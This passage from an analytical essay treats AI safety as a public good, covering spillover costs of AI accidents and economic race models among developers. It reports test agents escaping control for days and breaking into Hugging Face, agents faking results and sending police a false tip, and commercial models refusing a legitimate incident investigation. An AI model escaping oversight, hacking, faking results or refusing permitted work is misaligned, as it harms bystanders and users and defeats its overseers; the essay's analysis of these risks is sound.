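These losses came with some gains. Hugging Face closed the weaknesses that the agents had used, and OpenAI reported other weaknesses to the maker of the software that the agents had exploited inside OpenAI. Other users of that software are now a little safer without having paid for it.

This case is a poor basis for estimating the danger of ordinary chatbots, because OpenAI had removed safeguards to measure what its models could do. It later found that running the models with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software could reduce their tendency to compromise infrastructure in this test more than 100-fold. But developers run such tests to find out which safeguards a model needs, so the spillover came from OpenAI's safety practice. Funders of tests for dangerous capabilities should therefore budget for secure containment.

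Forlini reports that after the attack, Anthropic, another leading developer, searched its own records and found three similar but unrelated cases. The number of cases does not measure the loss, because cleaning up after one could take an afternoon or a month.

Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* adds that in October 2026 Anthropic's models tried to get into government sites and that one model sent police in Philadelphia a false tip about a homicide. A false tip takes up police time even if officers soon dismiss it, and the city's taxpayers pay for that time whether or not they have used Anthropic's products. Engadget also reports that OpenAI's agents hacked government websites, whereas the Associated Press said in September that they had probed such sites. The difference affects the estimate of harm because a failed attempt may do its target almost no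 harm.

The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that the testing organisation METR has documented 44 cases of misbehaviour by leading developers' agents, including escaping from tests, inventing results and doing things that users had not wanted. This is not a count of spillovers, because when an agent fakes a result, the person most likely to suffer is the user who relied on it. The total also does not show how often agents misbehave, because nobody knows how many incidents went unnoticed.

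### Misuse against third parties

Someone who misuses a model intends the harm, but the developer's decisions also affect the victim. In the schoolteacher's case, the stranger decides to make a sexual picture of her, and the developer decides which requests its image generator will refuse. The stranger is more to blame, but how much difference the developer made is a separate question.

Suppose that 1,000 people a year try to make such pictures of someone they know, and 300 would succeed with the tools already available. If a developer releases a generator without safeguards, 900 would succeed. Assuming one victim per success, the release adds 600 victims a year. Counting all 900 would overstate the developer's contribution. Some might count none because the users were to blame, but that would leave out the 600 added by the release. The same release would add more victims if existing tools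 all blocked such requests.

Misuse of AI can also involve devices owned by people who have no interest in AI. In October 2026, researchers at Anthropic warned that small AI models might be only months away from copying themselves between household devices, as a computer worm does. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Warns Of AI 'Worms' Spreading Across Smart Gadgets* (2026), the researchers based their calculations on Kimwolf, a network of hijacked devices controlled by criminals. At its peak, Kimwolf contained more than two million devices, mostly cheap television boxes.

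Decisions by at least four parties would contribute to such a worm: the attacker, the developer of the small model, the manufacturer of the television box and the box's owner. The owner might never notice anything wrong. Much of the damage could fall on whoever the attacker used the boxes against, so the owner has little reason to pay extra for a secure box and the manufacturer has little reason to build one. This spillover existed before AI, and making models safer would not remove it.

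The Anthropic researchers called their estimate rough because they based it on one type of gadget and one past network. Varun Chandrasekaran, a computer engineer at the University of Illinois, found the work unsurprising but cautioned that nobody had independently verified it. He thought people who use AI to improve their hacking were currently a bigger threat than AI systems acting on their own. Critics in the White House and Silicon Valley accuse Anthropic and OpenAI of stoking fear to get rules that would protect them from smaller rivals. That is a good reason to look for outside confirmation of the companies' warnings, which could be correct even if they are self-serving.

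Safeguards against misuse also have drawbacks. When Hugging Face tried to use commercial AI models to investigate the July attack, the models' safeguards blocked its requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, which anyone can download and run, and analysed more than 17,000 recorded events with it. The refusal was mainly a product defect, since Hugging Face was trying to use the commercial models as a customer and could go elsewhere. But if it had found no substitute, its users would have had to wait longer to learn whether the attack had affected them.

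### A catastrophe shared by everyone

If an AI system killed a large part of humanity, the dead would include its developer's staff, customers and shareholders. People who had never dealt with the developer would face the same risk as those who had, because nobody could buy a lower risk for themselves alone. Compensation would be largely meaningless. OpenAI could pay Hugging Face for its engineers' time, but no company could cover a loss on this scale, and there might be nobody left to receive the money.

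There is no such case to study, so we have to look to smaller accidents for evidence about the steps that might lead to one. AI agents would have to escape their developer's control, do enormous damage and continue until it was too late to stop them. The July attack, which OpenAI itself calls a "warning shot", is good evidence that agents can escape control for days.

The attack is much weaker evidence for the other steps. The damage was limited, and OpenAI began shutting down the tests on 19 July, eight days after the break-in started. OpenAI also recorded agents that refused to take part once they saw what the others were doing. More capable agents might cause more damage, be harder to stop and refuse less often, but showing this would take evidence beyond the July attack.

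Some accidents would fall between these extremes. Forlini reports that security experts expect further incidents and fear one that reaches a bank or a hospital. A hospital's patients would be bystanders, and they could suffer far more than Hugging Face did even if the accident stayed within one city.

### Damage to other developers

Customers cannot easily tell how careful a particular developer is, so they may judge it by news about the whole industry. Whether this causes a net loss depends on what they do next. If a bank cancels its contract with one developer and signs with another, the new supplier gains most of what the old one loses. If the bank gives up AI altogether because it wrongly distrusts a careful developer, the bank loses a useful service, the developer loses a sale, and nobody gains. But if the developer is careless, the bank has avoided a bad purchase.

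Investigations can spread burdens in a similar way. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, began looking into AI companies in the summer of 2026. Walker's *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* (2026) reported the inquiry on 30 September, and an FTC official told Reuters that it covered the whole industry. Curi's *Scoop* (2026) reported on 15 October that the FTC had demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic. An FTC spokesperson confirmed this, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026).

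The demands concern security incidents and safeguards as well as marketing and privacy, and Engadget adds that other AI companies may receive demands later. Answering them takes lawyers and engineers away from other work. Suppose one developer's accident leads to an inquiry into that developer and four rivals, and each company spends 2 million dollars on its answers. The rivals together pay 8 million dollars because of an accident at another company.

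The FTC's inquiry probably does not fit this example. According to Walker, it was under way before OpenAI disclosed its role in the attack on Hugging Face, so that disclosure cannot have started it, though later incidents may have widened it. Anthropic also had incidents of its own, so part of what it spends on answering the FTC results from its own conduct. If the FTC finds a careless developer and makes it change, customers and bystanders may gain more than the five companies spend.

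Anthropic's search of its own records is a clearer example of a spillover between developers. OpenAI's accident prompted the search, and Anthropic's staff did the work. But the search uncovered three intrusions, so the extra work was probably worthwhile on balance.

### Do developers already bear the cost?

Accidents also hurt the developer that causes them. It can lose customers, face lawsuits and damage its own systems, and its owners and staff would die in a catastrophe along with everyone else. If these losses are large enough, the developer will take precautions without any subsidy or rule.

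The July attack supports this objection quite well. OpenAI spent 3 million processor hours on its investigation. Forlini consulted three experts and valued those hours at between 4 million and 15 million dollars, with about 7 million as a safe estimate. The processor time may have come out of OpenAI's existing research budget, in which case OpenAI lost the research it would otherwise have done. OpenAI also paused some training and put its largest planned training run on hold. It was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, at a price that would depend partly on whether investors trusted it.

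Lotz (2026) reported in September that a public interest law group had sued OpenAI after the Hugging Face hack (*OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). The group wants a court to stop OpenAI's agents from hacking again, and OpenAI calls the suit meritless (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*). Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October under consumer-protection law.

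Criminal charges would further increase OpenAI's share of the loss. In August Schneier asked why the authorities had not charged OpenAI under US computer fraud law, and compared the attack to the Morris worm, an earlier experiment that escaped the laboratory. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Delangue, whose company was the main victim, said he believed there had been "no malicious intent".

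Hugging Face's disclosure gave no figure for its own costs, but OpenAI quite possibly lost more than all the outsiders together. The agents had also taken control of part of OpenAI's research network, so OpenAI would have had good reason to contain them even if it cared nothing for Hugging Face, but it did not. OpenAI says that the monitoring it had in place by late August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. The failure to contain the agents looks more like a misjudged risk than a decision to let outsiders bear the harm. Better information might have prevented it, while a charge for harming outsiders might have made little difference.

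The objection does much less well against larger accidents, because a company cannot lose more than it is worth. Call the developer's loss *D* and everyone else's loss *B*. The developer's share of the total is then

*s* = *D* / (*D* + *B*)

A precaution that lowers the chance of the accident by *r* is worth *rD* to the developer but *r*(*D* + *B*) to society. A developer that considers only its own losses will therefore pay at most the fraction *s* of what the precaution is worth to society. The following accidents are invented, and the last two columns show the value of a precaution that makes each accident one percentage point less likely.

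| Accident (amounts in millions of dollars) | Developer's loss | Others' loss | Developer's share | Value to developer | Value to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents under test break into another company | 20 | 5 | 80% | 0.2 | 0.25 |
| Agents shut down a group of hospitals | 200 | 1,800 | 10% | 2 | 20 |
| Agents disable a country's payment systems | 2,000 | 198,000 | 1% | 20 | 2,000 |

For the break-in, the developer refuses a worthwhile precaution only if it costs between 200,000 and 250,000 dollars, so a subsidy or rule would achieve very little. For the hospitals, it refuses a precaution that costs 10 million, although society would gain 20 million. For the payment systems, it would voluntarily pay 10 million, because even 1 per cent of such a large loss is more than that, but it would refuse to pay 100 million for a precaution worth 2 billion. A developer that bears only a small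 share of a loss may therefore still pay for some precautions.

The figures in the table also depend on people finding out whose system caused the accident. Hugging Face did not know who had attacked it until OpenAI came forward. If the developer's 200 million loss in the hospital case consists entirely of lawsuits and lost customers, and there is only an even chance that anyone will identify the developer, its expected loss from an accident falls to 100 million. A precaution worth 20 million to society is then worth only 1 million to the developer.

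For a catastrophe that kills everyone, the harm can be counted in lives instead of dollars. Suppose a developer's staff and owners number 10,000 in a world of 8 billion people. A precaution that lowers the chance of the catastrophe by one in a million prevents 8,000 expected deaths, of which 0.01 are among the developer's own people. They have good reason to want to live, but their own survival is only one part in 800,000 of the benefit. The rest of the benefit affects their decision only if they care about strangers or someone else makes them take strangers into account.

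## Why competing developers supply too little safety

Competition can reduce safety in two ways, which people making the public-good argument often conflate. One is free riding, in which a developer ignores what its safety work would be worth to others and leaves the work to them. The other is racing, in which a developer cuts safety work because it takes time, and a developer that releases its systems later than its rivals may lose customers, investors or its lead in the industry. A developer may race even if it has to pay for all the harm it causes.

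Suppose a developer could test a new model for one more month before releasing it. In this invented example, the extra month would reduce expected accident losses by 40 million dollars, 15 million for the developer and 25 million for others. But a rival is about to release a similar model, and the developer would lose customers worth 35 million to the rival during that month. The table shows what the developer gains from the extra month if the testing costs 10 million and if it costs 20 million.

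| Developer's net gain (millions of dollars) | Testing costs 10 | Testing costs 20 |
|---|---|---|
| No remedy | −30 | −40 |
| Developer must pay for others' losses | −5 | −15 |
| Common rule makes the rival wait too | +5 | −5 |
| Both remedies | +30 | +20 |

Society gains from the test in both columns, because the benefit of 40 million exceeds the cost of 20 million. The 35 million that the developer would lose to its rival is only a transfer if the rival's model serves the customers equally well. Making the developer pay for others' losses does not solve the problem, because it still fears losing its customers. A rule that applies to its rival too removes that fear, which is enough to get the cheaper test done. For the more expensive test, the developer must also be made to account for the 25 million in losses to others.

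Racing can occur between only two developers, whereas Musgrave's free-rider argument required a large group. Racing also affects safety practice more directly than safety research, because testing a model for another month delays its release, while publishing a finished safety method need not.

### The first model of the race

Formal work on this problem goes back to *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), which models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, and its *s* is the probability that its AI does not cause a disaster. If there is no disaster, the winner gets a payoff of 1 and every other team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is "enmity". If there is a disaster, every team gets 0. Enmity ranges from 0, where a team does not mind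 who wins, to 1, where it regards a rival's victory as no better than a disaster.

Take two teams that know each other's capabilities, and let the leader be ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower can overtake it by choosing slightly less than *s* − Δ. The follower would then get about *s* − Δ, compared with (1 − *e*)*s* if it let the leader win. It holds back as long as

(1 − *e*)*s* ≥ *s* − Δ, or equivalently *s* ≤ Δ / *e*

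The leader therefore chooses a safety level of Δ/*e*, or 1 if Δ/*e* is greater than 1. With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, it chooses a safety level of 0.3, so the chance of disaster is 70 per cent. If the enmity is 0.5, the safety level rises to 0.6 and the chance of disaster falls to 40 per cent.

*Racing to the precipice* finds that more teams and more enmity between them can each increase the danger, especially when risk-taking matters more than skill. It also finds, to its authors' surprise, that the danger grows when the teams know more about each other.

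All of the danger in this model comes from racing. If *e* is 0, the leader chooses complete safety even though it ignores the harm a disaster would do to others, because the only drawback of safety in the model is lost speed. Real safety work also uses staff and computing power, which a developer would have to pay for even if it had no rivals. The model also lets each team decide only once, so a team cannot slow down in response to seeing a rival slow down.

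*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) uses the same elements and describes a race to the bottom, in which each firm's cuts to safety encourage its competitors to cut theirs. A windfall clause, which is a commitment to share extremely large profits from AI, would lower *e* because a developer that came second would still receive something.

### More developers and more speed

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) study firms competing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as people. Each firm divides scarce resources between speed and safety. Spending on speed gives it a better chance of being first, while spending on safety lowers the risk of catastrophe but delays AGI. When the industry's resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes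 to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in catastrophe.

When the number of firms exceeds a critical level, they race to build AGI even though each expects that achieving it would leave the firm worse off. In the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it joined the race, so it may as well join and hope to win.

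Suppose two firms are already racing and a third is deciding whether to join. Whoever wins, there is a 50 per cent chance of a catastrophe that costs every firm 100 billion dollars. If there is no catastrophe, the winner earns 60 billion. Even a firm that was certain to win would lose 20 billion on average. But the third firm expects to lose 50 billion if it stays out and only 40 billion if it joins with a one-in-three chance of winning, so it joins. The other two have the same reason to stay in, although all three would be better off if nobody raced.

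The critical number of firms also matters for rules on computing power. More resources per firm always bring AGI sooner, but their effect on the risk of catastrophe reverses at that number. In an industry with few firms, extra resources can make AGI safer because each firm can devote more to both safety and speed. Limiting computing power in such an industry could therefore increase the risk.

The result about splitting resources among more firms assumes that the industry's total resources are fixed. A new developer usually brings money from its own investors, so its arrival changes both the number of firms and the total. Firms in the model also decide only once, as they do in Armstrong and colleagues' model.

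### When a shared catastrophe cancels out

The third firm's expected loss from a catastrophe was 50 billion whether or not it joined, so that loss did not affect its decision. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan 2026) generalizes this argument. Its players are two "sovereign agents", so the model fits the United States and China better than companies, but the algebra is the same for both.

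One player, the leader, deploys AGI first, and the other is the follower. Let *V* be the value of AGI that works as intended and *p* the chance that it does. The leader pays an investment cost *I*, the follower gets a share *S* of the value, and a catastrophe costs each player *D*. Their expected payoffs are

Leader: (1 − *S*)*pV* − (1 − *p*)*D* − *I*

Follower: *SpV* − (1 − *p*)*D*

A player prefers to lead if the leader's payoff is higher. The term (1 − *p*)*D* appears in both payoffs and cancels, so the condition is

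*V* > *I* / ((1 − 2*S*)*p*)

However large the catastrophe, it does not affect the choice between leading and following. It does affect whether deployment is worthwhile for the leader, which requires a positive payoff:

*V* > (*I* + (1 − *p*)*D*) / ((1 − *S*)*p*)

If *V* lies between these two thresholds, a player deploys AGI despite expecting a loss. Tan calls this range the "suicide region". Someone who counted both players' losses would wait even longer, until *V* exceeded (*I* + 2(1 − *p*)*D*) / *p*. The table gives the thresholds for an invented case where *I* is 10, *p* is 0.5 and the follower gets nothing.

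| Cost of catastrophe to each player | Players race if *V* exceeds | Leader gains if *V* exceeds | Both together gain if *V* exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 | 120 | 220 |
| 200 | 20 | 220 | 420 |

In the first row, racing accounts for the gap between 20 and 120, and the leader's disregard of the follower's loss accounts for the gap between 120 and 220. Doubling the loss from a catastrophe widens both gaps but does not change the racing threshold.

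The cancellation depends on a strong assumption. If one player waits, the other deploys straight away, with the same risk. Suppose instead that the other player deploys with probability *q*, and that otherwise neither does and both get nothing. With *S* at 0, a player then deploys only if

*pV* > *I* + (1 − *q*)(1 − *p*)*D*

If *q* is 0.5, the racing threshold rises from 20 to 70 when *D* is 100 and to 120 when *D* is 200. A larger catastrophe deters the players again once there is a real chance that both will hold back. Tan accepts the related point that a player who could verify that its rival was far from ready would again consider whether deployment was worthwhile.

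Distrust of a rival, by contrast, gives a player more reason to deploy first. If a player thinks its own AGI has a 0.5 chance of working as intended but its rival's has only a 0.4 chance, letting the rival go first adds 0.1 × 100 = 10 to the player's expected loss from catastrophe. That equals its whole investment cost, so it would deploy first for any positive *V*. Tan calls this extra incentive the "saviour premium" and attributes the reasoning to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Elon Musk, who launched the AI company xAI.

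Sharing the prize would weaken the incentive to race. In the first row of the table, guaranteeing the follower about 45 per cent of the value would raise the racing threshold from 20 to 220. A penalty of 2*D* on a leader whose AGI caused a catastrophe would do the same, but Tan concedes that nobody could put up twice the cost of a global catastrophe as security.

### When self-interested firms slow down

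Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that observe each other and can change how fast they build capability at any time. A safety threshold, which might represent the state of alignment research, rises at a steady rate that is slower than the firms' top speed. There is no danger while the more capable firm stays at or below the threshold. Once it is above, a disaster can occur at any moment and end both firms' profits, and the risk may grow as the firm moves further above the threshold. Each firm's profits rise with its own capability and fall with its rival's.

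The firms race when the risk is low and pace themselves when it is high. When pacing, the leader stops at a chosen distance above the threshold until either safety or its rival catches up. At intermediate levels of risk, either outcome is possible because each firm's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do, so credible assurance about the other's plans might be enough to slow both.

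A larger danger can deter these firms because a leader that pauses makes everyone safer, at least until its rival catches up. In Tan's model, by contrast, waiting achieves nothing because the rival deploys anyway. Which model is more realistic therefore depends on how far apart the developers are and how quickly each could overtake the other.

Firms may choose to race even when the risk of disaster is high. Suppose that each firm's profits grow by 10 per cent a year if both race and by 6 per cent if both keep to the safety threshold, and that the annual risk of disaster is constant above the threshold. Starting from the threshold, both firms do better by racing if that risk is less than 4 per cent, the difference in growth. At 3 per cent they would race, despite a 26 per cent chance of disaster within ten years. Above 4 per cent, they would do better if both kept to the threshold, but each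 might still be tempted to pull ahead.

Fudenberg and Koh find that more patient firms and faster progress on safety both favour pacing, but a race is still possible even when safety progresses nearly as fast as the firms' top speed. They find that hidden capabilities make pacing harder, whereas Armstrong and colleagues found that knowledge of rivals increased the danger. One likely reason is that the teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model could not respond to what they learned.

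The safety threshold rises at no cost to anyone, so these firms have no safety research to pay for or free-ride on. They also count a disaster only as lost profits. Fudenberg and Koh point out that firms would find it easier to pace themselves if they cared about losses to society.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing is not even in a racer's own interest. It acknowledges that supporters of racing see a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would do better if neither raced. But it argues that these supporters underestimate the risks, may overestimate the benefits of winning, and overlook that racing makes opponents more likely to race. If that is right, part of the shortfall in safety comes from a mistake that better information could correct without a common rule.

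### How much each cause contributes

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to calculate how much of the danger comes from racing and how much from developers ignoring the harm they do to one another. The paper, dated November 2026, has not been peer reviewed. Its inputs are illustrative, and several come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan used Anthropic's Claude to derive the algebra and write the code, then checked the results.

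Three developers go through a "takeoff period", which starts with AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each chooses a fixed share of its computing power for capability research. Safety research gets 5 per cent and customers get the rest. Total computing power doubles every six months.

The danger in any month rises with the models' capability and the speed of progress, and it falls as safety knowledge accumulates. Slowing down means more months of exposure to dangerous systems but also more time to learn how to control the next ones. With Gan's inputs, the extra learning outweighs the extra exposure for developers at racing speed, so slowing down makes them safer. If all three developers put half their computing power into capability research, the takeoff takes 18 months and the chance of catastrophe is 75 per cent.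 A catastrophe at any one of them destroys what all three have at stake.

Arriving early also improves a developer's chance of winning a commercial prize worth half of the industry's value. A one-year head start multiplies its odds against a rival by 2.5, so a developer a year ahead of two rivals who are level with each other has a 55 per cent chance of winning.

Gan then asks how much safer another month must make the world before a developer will accept the delay. The measure is cumulative hazard, the sum of the monthly risks, which is close to the probability of catastrophe when both are small. Let *v* be the amount by which cumulative hazard falls if all three developers take an extra month. If only one does, it falls by a third of that. The month costs this developer 0.25 per cent of its expected payoff because the payoff arrives later, and another 2.5 per cent because its chance of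 winning the prize falls. It accepts the delay only if

*v*/3 ≥ 0.25% + 2.5%, or *v* ≥ 8.25%

Under a common rule all three developers wait together. The whole of *v* then counts and nobody's chance of the prize changes, so the condition is only

*v* ≥ 0.25%

A racing developer therefore wants 33 times as much safety in return for a month's delay. Gan removes the two causes one at a time to separate their effects. In one case, a lottery awards the prize, so speed brings no advantage. In the other, developers still compete for the prize, but each fully accounts for the danger its own research poses to all three.

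| | Least *v* for another month | Computing power for capability research | Takeoff (months) | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 8.25% | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| Developers count all the danger they create for one another | 2.75% | 3.1% | 37 | 33% |
| No reward for speed | 0.75% | 0.33% | 55 | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |

(The 37 months follow from Gan's formula for arrival dates.)

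The common rule lowers the chance of catastrophe by 69 percentage points. Removing the contest for the prize achieves 63 of those points, or 91 per cent of the reduction. But if developers already take full account of the danger to one another, the chance has already fallen to 33 per cent, and removing the contest then achieves only 39 per cent of the 69-point reduction. The order matters because the two causes multiply. A developer that counts only a third of the danger needs three times as large a safety gain to justify any given loss from delay, so the contest's 2.5 per cent becomes 7.5 per cent.

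Averaged over the two orders, racing explains 65 per cent of the gap. When Gan repeats the calculation with a 25 per cent chance of catastrophe under racing, the average falls to 44 per cent. Racing is therefore the larger cause if an uncontrolled takeoff is as dangerous as the AI Futures Project supposes, but if it is a third as dangerous, developers' disregard for the harm they do to one another matters more.

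If the danger is lower still, the contest may not be needed to explain developers' speed. Below a danger of about 11.8 per cent, developers in the model would put more than half their computing power into capability research even without a prize for speed. Surveys of AI researchers report median estimates of 5 to 10 per cent, but these are not directly comparable because Gan's figures assume a takeoff at full speed.

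Gan also assumed the strength of the contest rather than measuring it, choosing the value that makes three developers spend half their computing power on capability research. This attributes to competition any haste that the other causes do not explain. If developers hurry partly because they are overconfident about safety, the method wrongly counts that haste as an effect of competition. The results depend heavily on the chosen value. If the contest were half as decisive, developers would put 8 per cent of their computing power into capability research and the chance of catastrophe would be 49 per cent. If it were twice as decisive, the figures would be 95 and 81 per cent.

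The 69 months are not an estimate of what would be best for society, because Gan's common rule maximises only the developers' joint payoff. It leaves out bystanders' losses and customers' benefits, so it falls well short of Samuelson's condition. A bystander who expects little from advanced AI might want a longer delay, while a patient waiting for a cure might want a shorter one. The decomposition is also limited to the harm that three companies do to one another, whereas the public-good argument is mostly about harm to everyone else.

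A rule that cut capability research to 0.06 per cent of computing power would almost stop it. If the rule could delay the takeoff by no more than 12 months, the best outcome would be a research share of 7.7 per cent, a takeoff of 30 months and a 47 per cent chance of catastrophe. This would still achieve about 40 per cent of the improvement possible under the unrestricted rule.

### Why one developer's restraint achieves little

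Suppose one of Gan's three developers cuts its research to 0.06 per cent and the other two remain free to choose. They slow down from 50 to 35 per cent, because each now has only one serious competitor. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 per cent. This drop is 27 per cent of the reduction that the common rule achieves.

Most of that improvement comes from the first developer's own restraint. Even if its rivals had not reacted, the chance would have fallen to about 61 per cent. But two thirds of the danger comes from systems the first developer does not control. By Gan's formulas, restraint also cuts its chance of winning the prize from a third to about 1 per cent.

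Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more optimistic. They find that if one firm can convincingly commit to moving more cautiously, its competitors should slow down too, and all of them can end up better off. In Gan's model, how rivals respond to a small cut by one developer depends on the size of the prize. With three developers, rivals slow down if the prize is worth more than three times what each company would be worth without it, and speed up if it is worth less than that. Gan's inputs put the prize exactly at this threshold, so if it were slightly smaller, rivals would speed up in response to a small cut.

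A joint promise to go slowly would not last without enforcement, because every developer would gain by breaking it. Once all three had slowed to the pace of the common rule, another month of delay would reduce cumulative hazard by only 0.25 per cent, but each developer needs a reduction of 8.25 per cent to make waiting worthwhile.

The number of developers also matters in Gan's model. Two developers would put 11 per cent of their computing power into capability research, with a 53 per cent chance of catastrophe. Four would put in 95 per cent, the most the model allows, with an 81 per cent chance. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find an effect in the same direction, even though Gan gives each new developer its own computing power instead of dividing a fixed total.

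### Adding safety research without slowing down

A government could require developers to do more safety research without regulating their speed. In Gan's model, raising every developer's safety share from 5 to 25 per cent of computing power lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 53.6 per cent. Adding a common rule on speed lowers it to 4.1 per cent.

The effect is modest partly because of diminishing returns. Gan assumes that half of what developers learn about safety requires no dedicated computing power and that the other half grows with the square root of the amount they use. Five times as much computing power therefore produces only about 1.6 times as much learning.

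The developers also respond to the lower danger by going faster, raising capability research from 50 to 75 per cent of their computing power. Gan finds the same response when safety research becomes 25 per cent more productive. The chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 63 per cent if the developers kept the same speed, but they speed up and it falls only to 66 per cent. Wider use can similarly cancel part of the benefit of a published safety method.

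If developers put 25 per cent of their computing power into safety and 75 per cent into capability research, they have none left to serve customers. This is possible in the model only because their payoffs leave out customer revenue during the takeoff. Real developers would want to keep that revenue, so they would probably speed up less and the required safety research would achieve more. Even on Gan's figures, cutting the chance of catastrophe by 21 percentage points could be worth an enormous amount.

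### What developers' leaders and staff say

In September 2026 Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for slowing the development of AI capabilities so that safety research and institutions can catch up. Gan cites the essay for a common industry objection, that a developer that slows down may lose its commercial lead to a rival. According to the news agency ANI, Amodei proposed putting independent evaluators inside the companies, coordinating the pace across the industry and cooperating globally, but the evaluators were the only step Anthropic committed to taking without waiting for others. The race models would predict much the same choice, since outside evaluators need not reduce a developer's lead by much.

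Fudenberg and Koh report that other leaders, including Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Musk, soon expressed support. More than 1,300 computer scientists, including developers' staff, signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, urging the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to pace AI development. These tools would help with racing, because each developer could check that its rivals were slowing down too. They would help much less with free riding, because they would not fund any safety research.

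Critics warn that government intervention could mainly protect the leading companies and their profits. Bueno de Mesquita told the University of Chicago that firms asking for industry-wide rules may not be acting purely out of public spirit, because common limits also relieve the pressure on each firm. In Gan's model, the common rule raises the developers' joint payoff, so selfish developers would support it as readily as those worried about safety. Developers' calls for regulation are therefore weak evidence about their motives or about how strong the race is.

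Developers' voluntary actions are better evidence. OpenAI paused some of its training after the July attack without waiting for a common rule. Race models can allow for this. In Gan's model, a month's delay reduces a single developer's expected payoff by less than 3 per cent, so a short pause can be worthwhile if it removes enough danger. Racing developers may still pause, but for less time than if their rivals had to pause too.

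## Whose effort decides the outcome

Public goods differ in how separate efforts combine, and this determines who has to act. When one of the three developers in Gan's race model slows down alone, most of the danger remains, because it comes from the other two. But if one developer invents a better safety method and publishes it, the other two can use it.

### Sum, minimum and maximum

Economists traditionally treated the supply of a public good as the sum of everyone's contributions, or "total effort". *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1983) added two rules. Under the weakest-link rule, supply equals the smallest contribution, and under the best-shot rule it equals the largest.

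Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* illustrates the rules with a city's defences. If the wall's strength depends on the combined work of all its builders, total effort decides the outcome. If the wall varies in height and the attackers climb over the lowest point, the weakest link decides it. If the city has several walls and only the highest matters, the best shot decides it.

Anomaly (2009), reviewing Scott Barrett's book *Why Cooperate?*, gives modern examples. Climate change depends on total emissions, so it hardly matters what Monaco does. Polio eradication fails if a single country lets the disease survive. One country could protect all the others from an asteroid by building a missile system to deflect it.

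Now take three developers, A, B and C, that make safety efforts of 2, 5 and 9 units.

| Rule | Good supplied | Who can raise it by adding one unit | Supply if a fourth developer joins with an effort of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total effort | 16 | A, B or C | 17 |
| Weakest link | 2 | Only A | 1 |
| Best shot | 9 | Only C | 9 |

Under the weakest-link rule, three of B's units and seven of C's achieve nothing. Under the best-shot rule, all of A's and B's effort is wasted, and B would have to add five units to change the outcome. A grant that pays B for one more unit therefore helps only under the total-effort rule.

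The incentive to free ride also changes. Now let 2, 5 and 9 be the amounts that A, B and C would each supply if the good depended on that developer alone. If every unit costs a developer the same, as Varian assumes, C supplies 9 under total effort, and A and B supply nothing because 9 is already more than either would supply alone. The total falls from 16 to 9. A and B also supply nothing under the best-shot rule, but the level of the good stays at 9.

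Under the weakest-link rule, A cannot free ride, because any cut it makes reduces its own protection. B and C cut back to 2, since anything more would be wasted. Hirshleifer concluded that the shortfall is much smaller under this rule than under the total-effort rule, and worse under the best-shot rule. He used the result to explain why people often behave unselfishly in disasters, when a community's survival may depend on each person doing their part.

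That conclusion should not reassure people outside the three companies, because A stops at 2 based on its own gain and doesn't consider how they benefit.

Low expectations can also reduce supply. If A, B and C each expect the others to make an effort of 1, none has a reason to do more. Varian shows that developers avoid this if they act in turn and see what the others have done, because the first to act knows that the rest will match its effort, up to the level A is willing to supply.

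*An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) found that people free rode least under the weakest-link rule and most under best shot, much as the theory predicts. But the participants acted in turn, which removes the trap. *Voluntary Provision of Public Goods with Private Information* (Barbieri and Malueg) examined groups in which each member knows only its own costs. It found several possible outcomes under the weakest-link rule, and even the best was inefficient. Developers know little about one another's safety costs, so the experiments probably make their position look better than it is.

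The rules also need different legal remedies. Under total effort, Varian would make whoever can prevent a failure most cheaply pay for everyone's losses. The others then have no reason to take care, since they will be fully compensated, but their effort isn't needed. Under the weakest-link rule, everyone's effort is needed, so Varian recommends that courts set a standard of care and make anyone who falls below it pay.

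### Restraint and common standards

Barrett's classification, which AI Impacts reproduces, has two more types. Mutual restraint depends on everyone refraining from something, such as using nuclear weapons. A common standard depends on everyone doing the same thing, as when shipping countries adopt one set of rules for oil tankers.

One party can spoil the result under restraint, as under the weakest-link rule, but for a different reason. A poor country may want to eradicate polio but lack the money, and richer countries can pay for it. A country that tests a nuclear weapon usually does so because it expects to gain. Barrett therefore lists restraint as needing no cost sharing but being hard to enforce.

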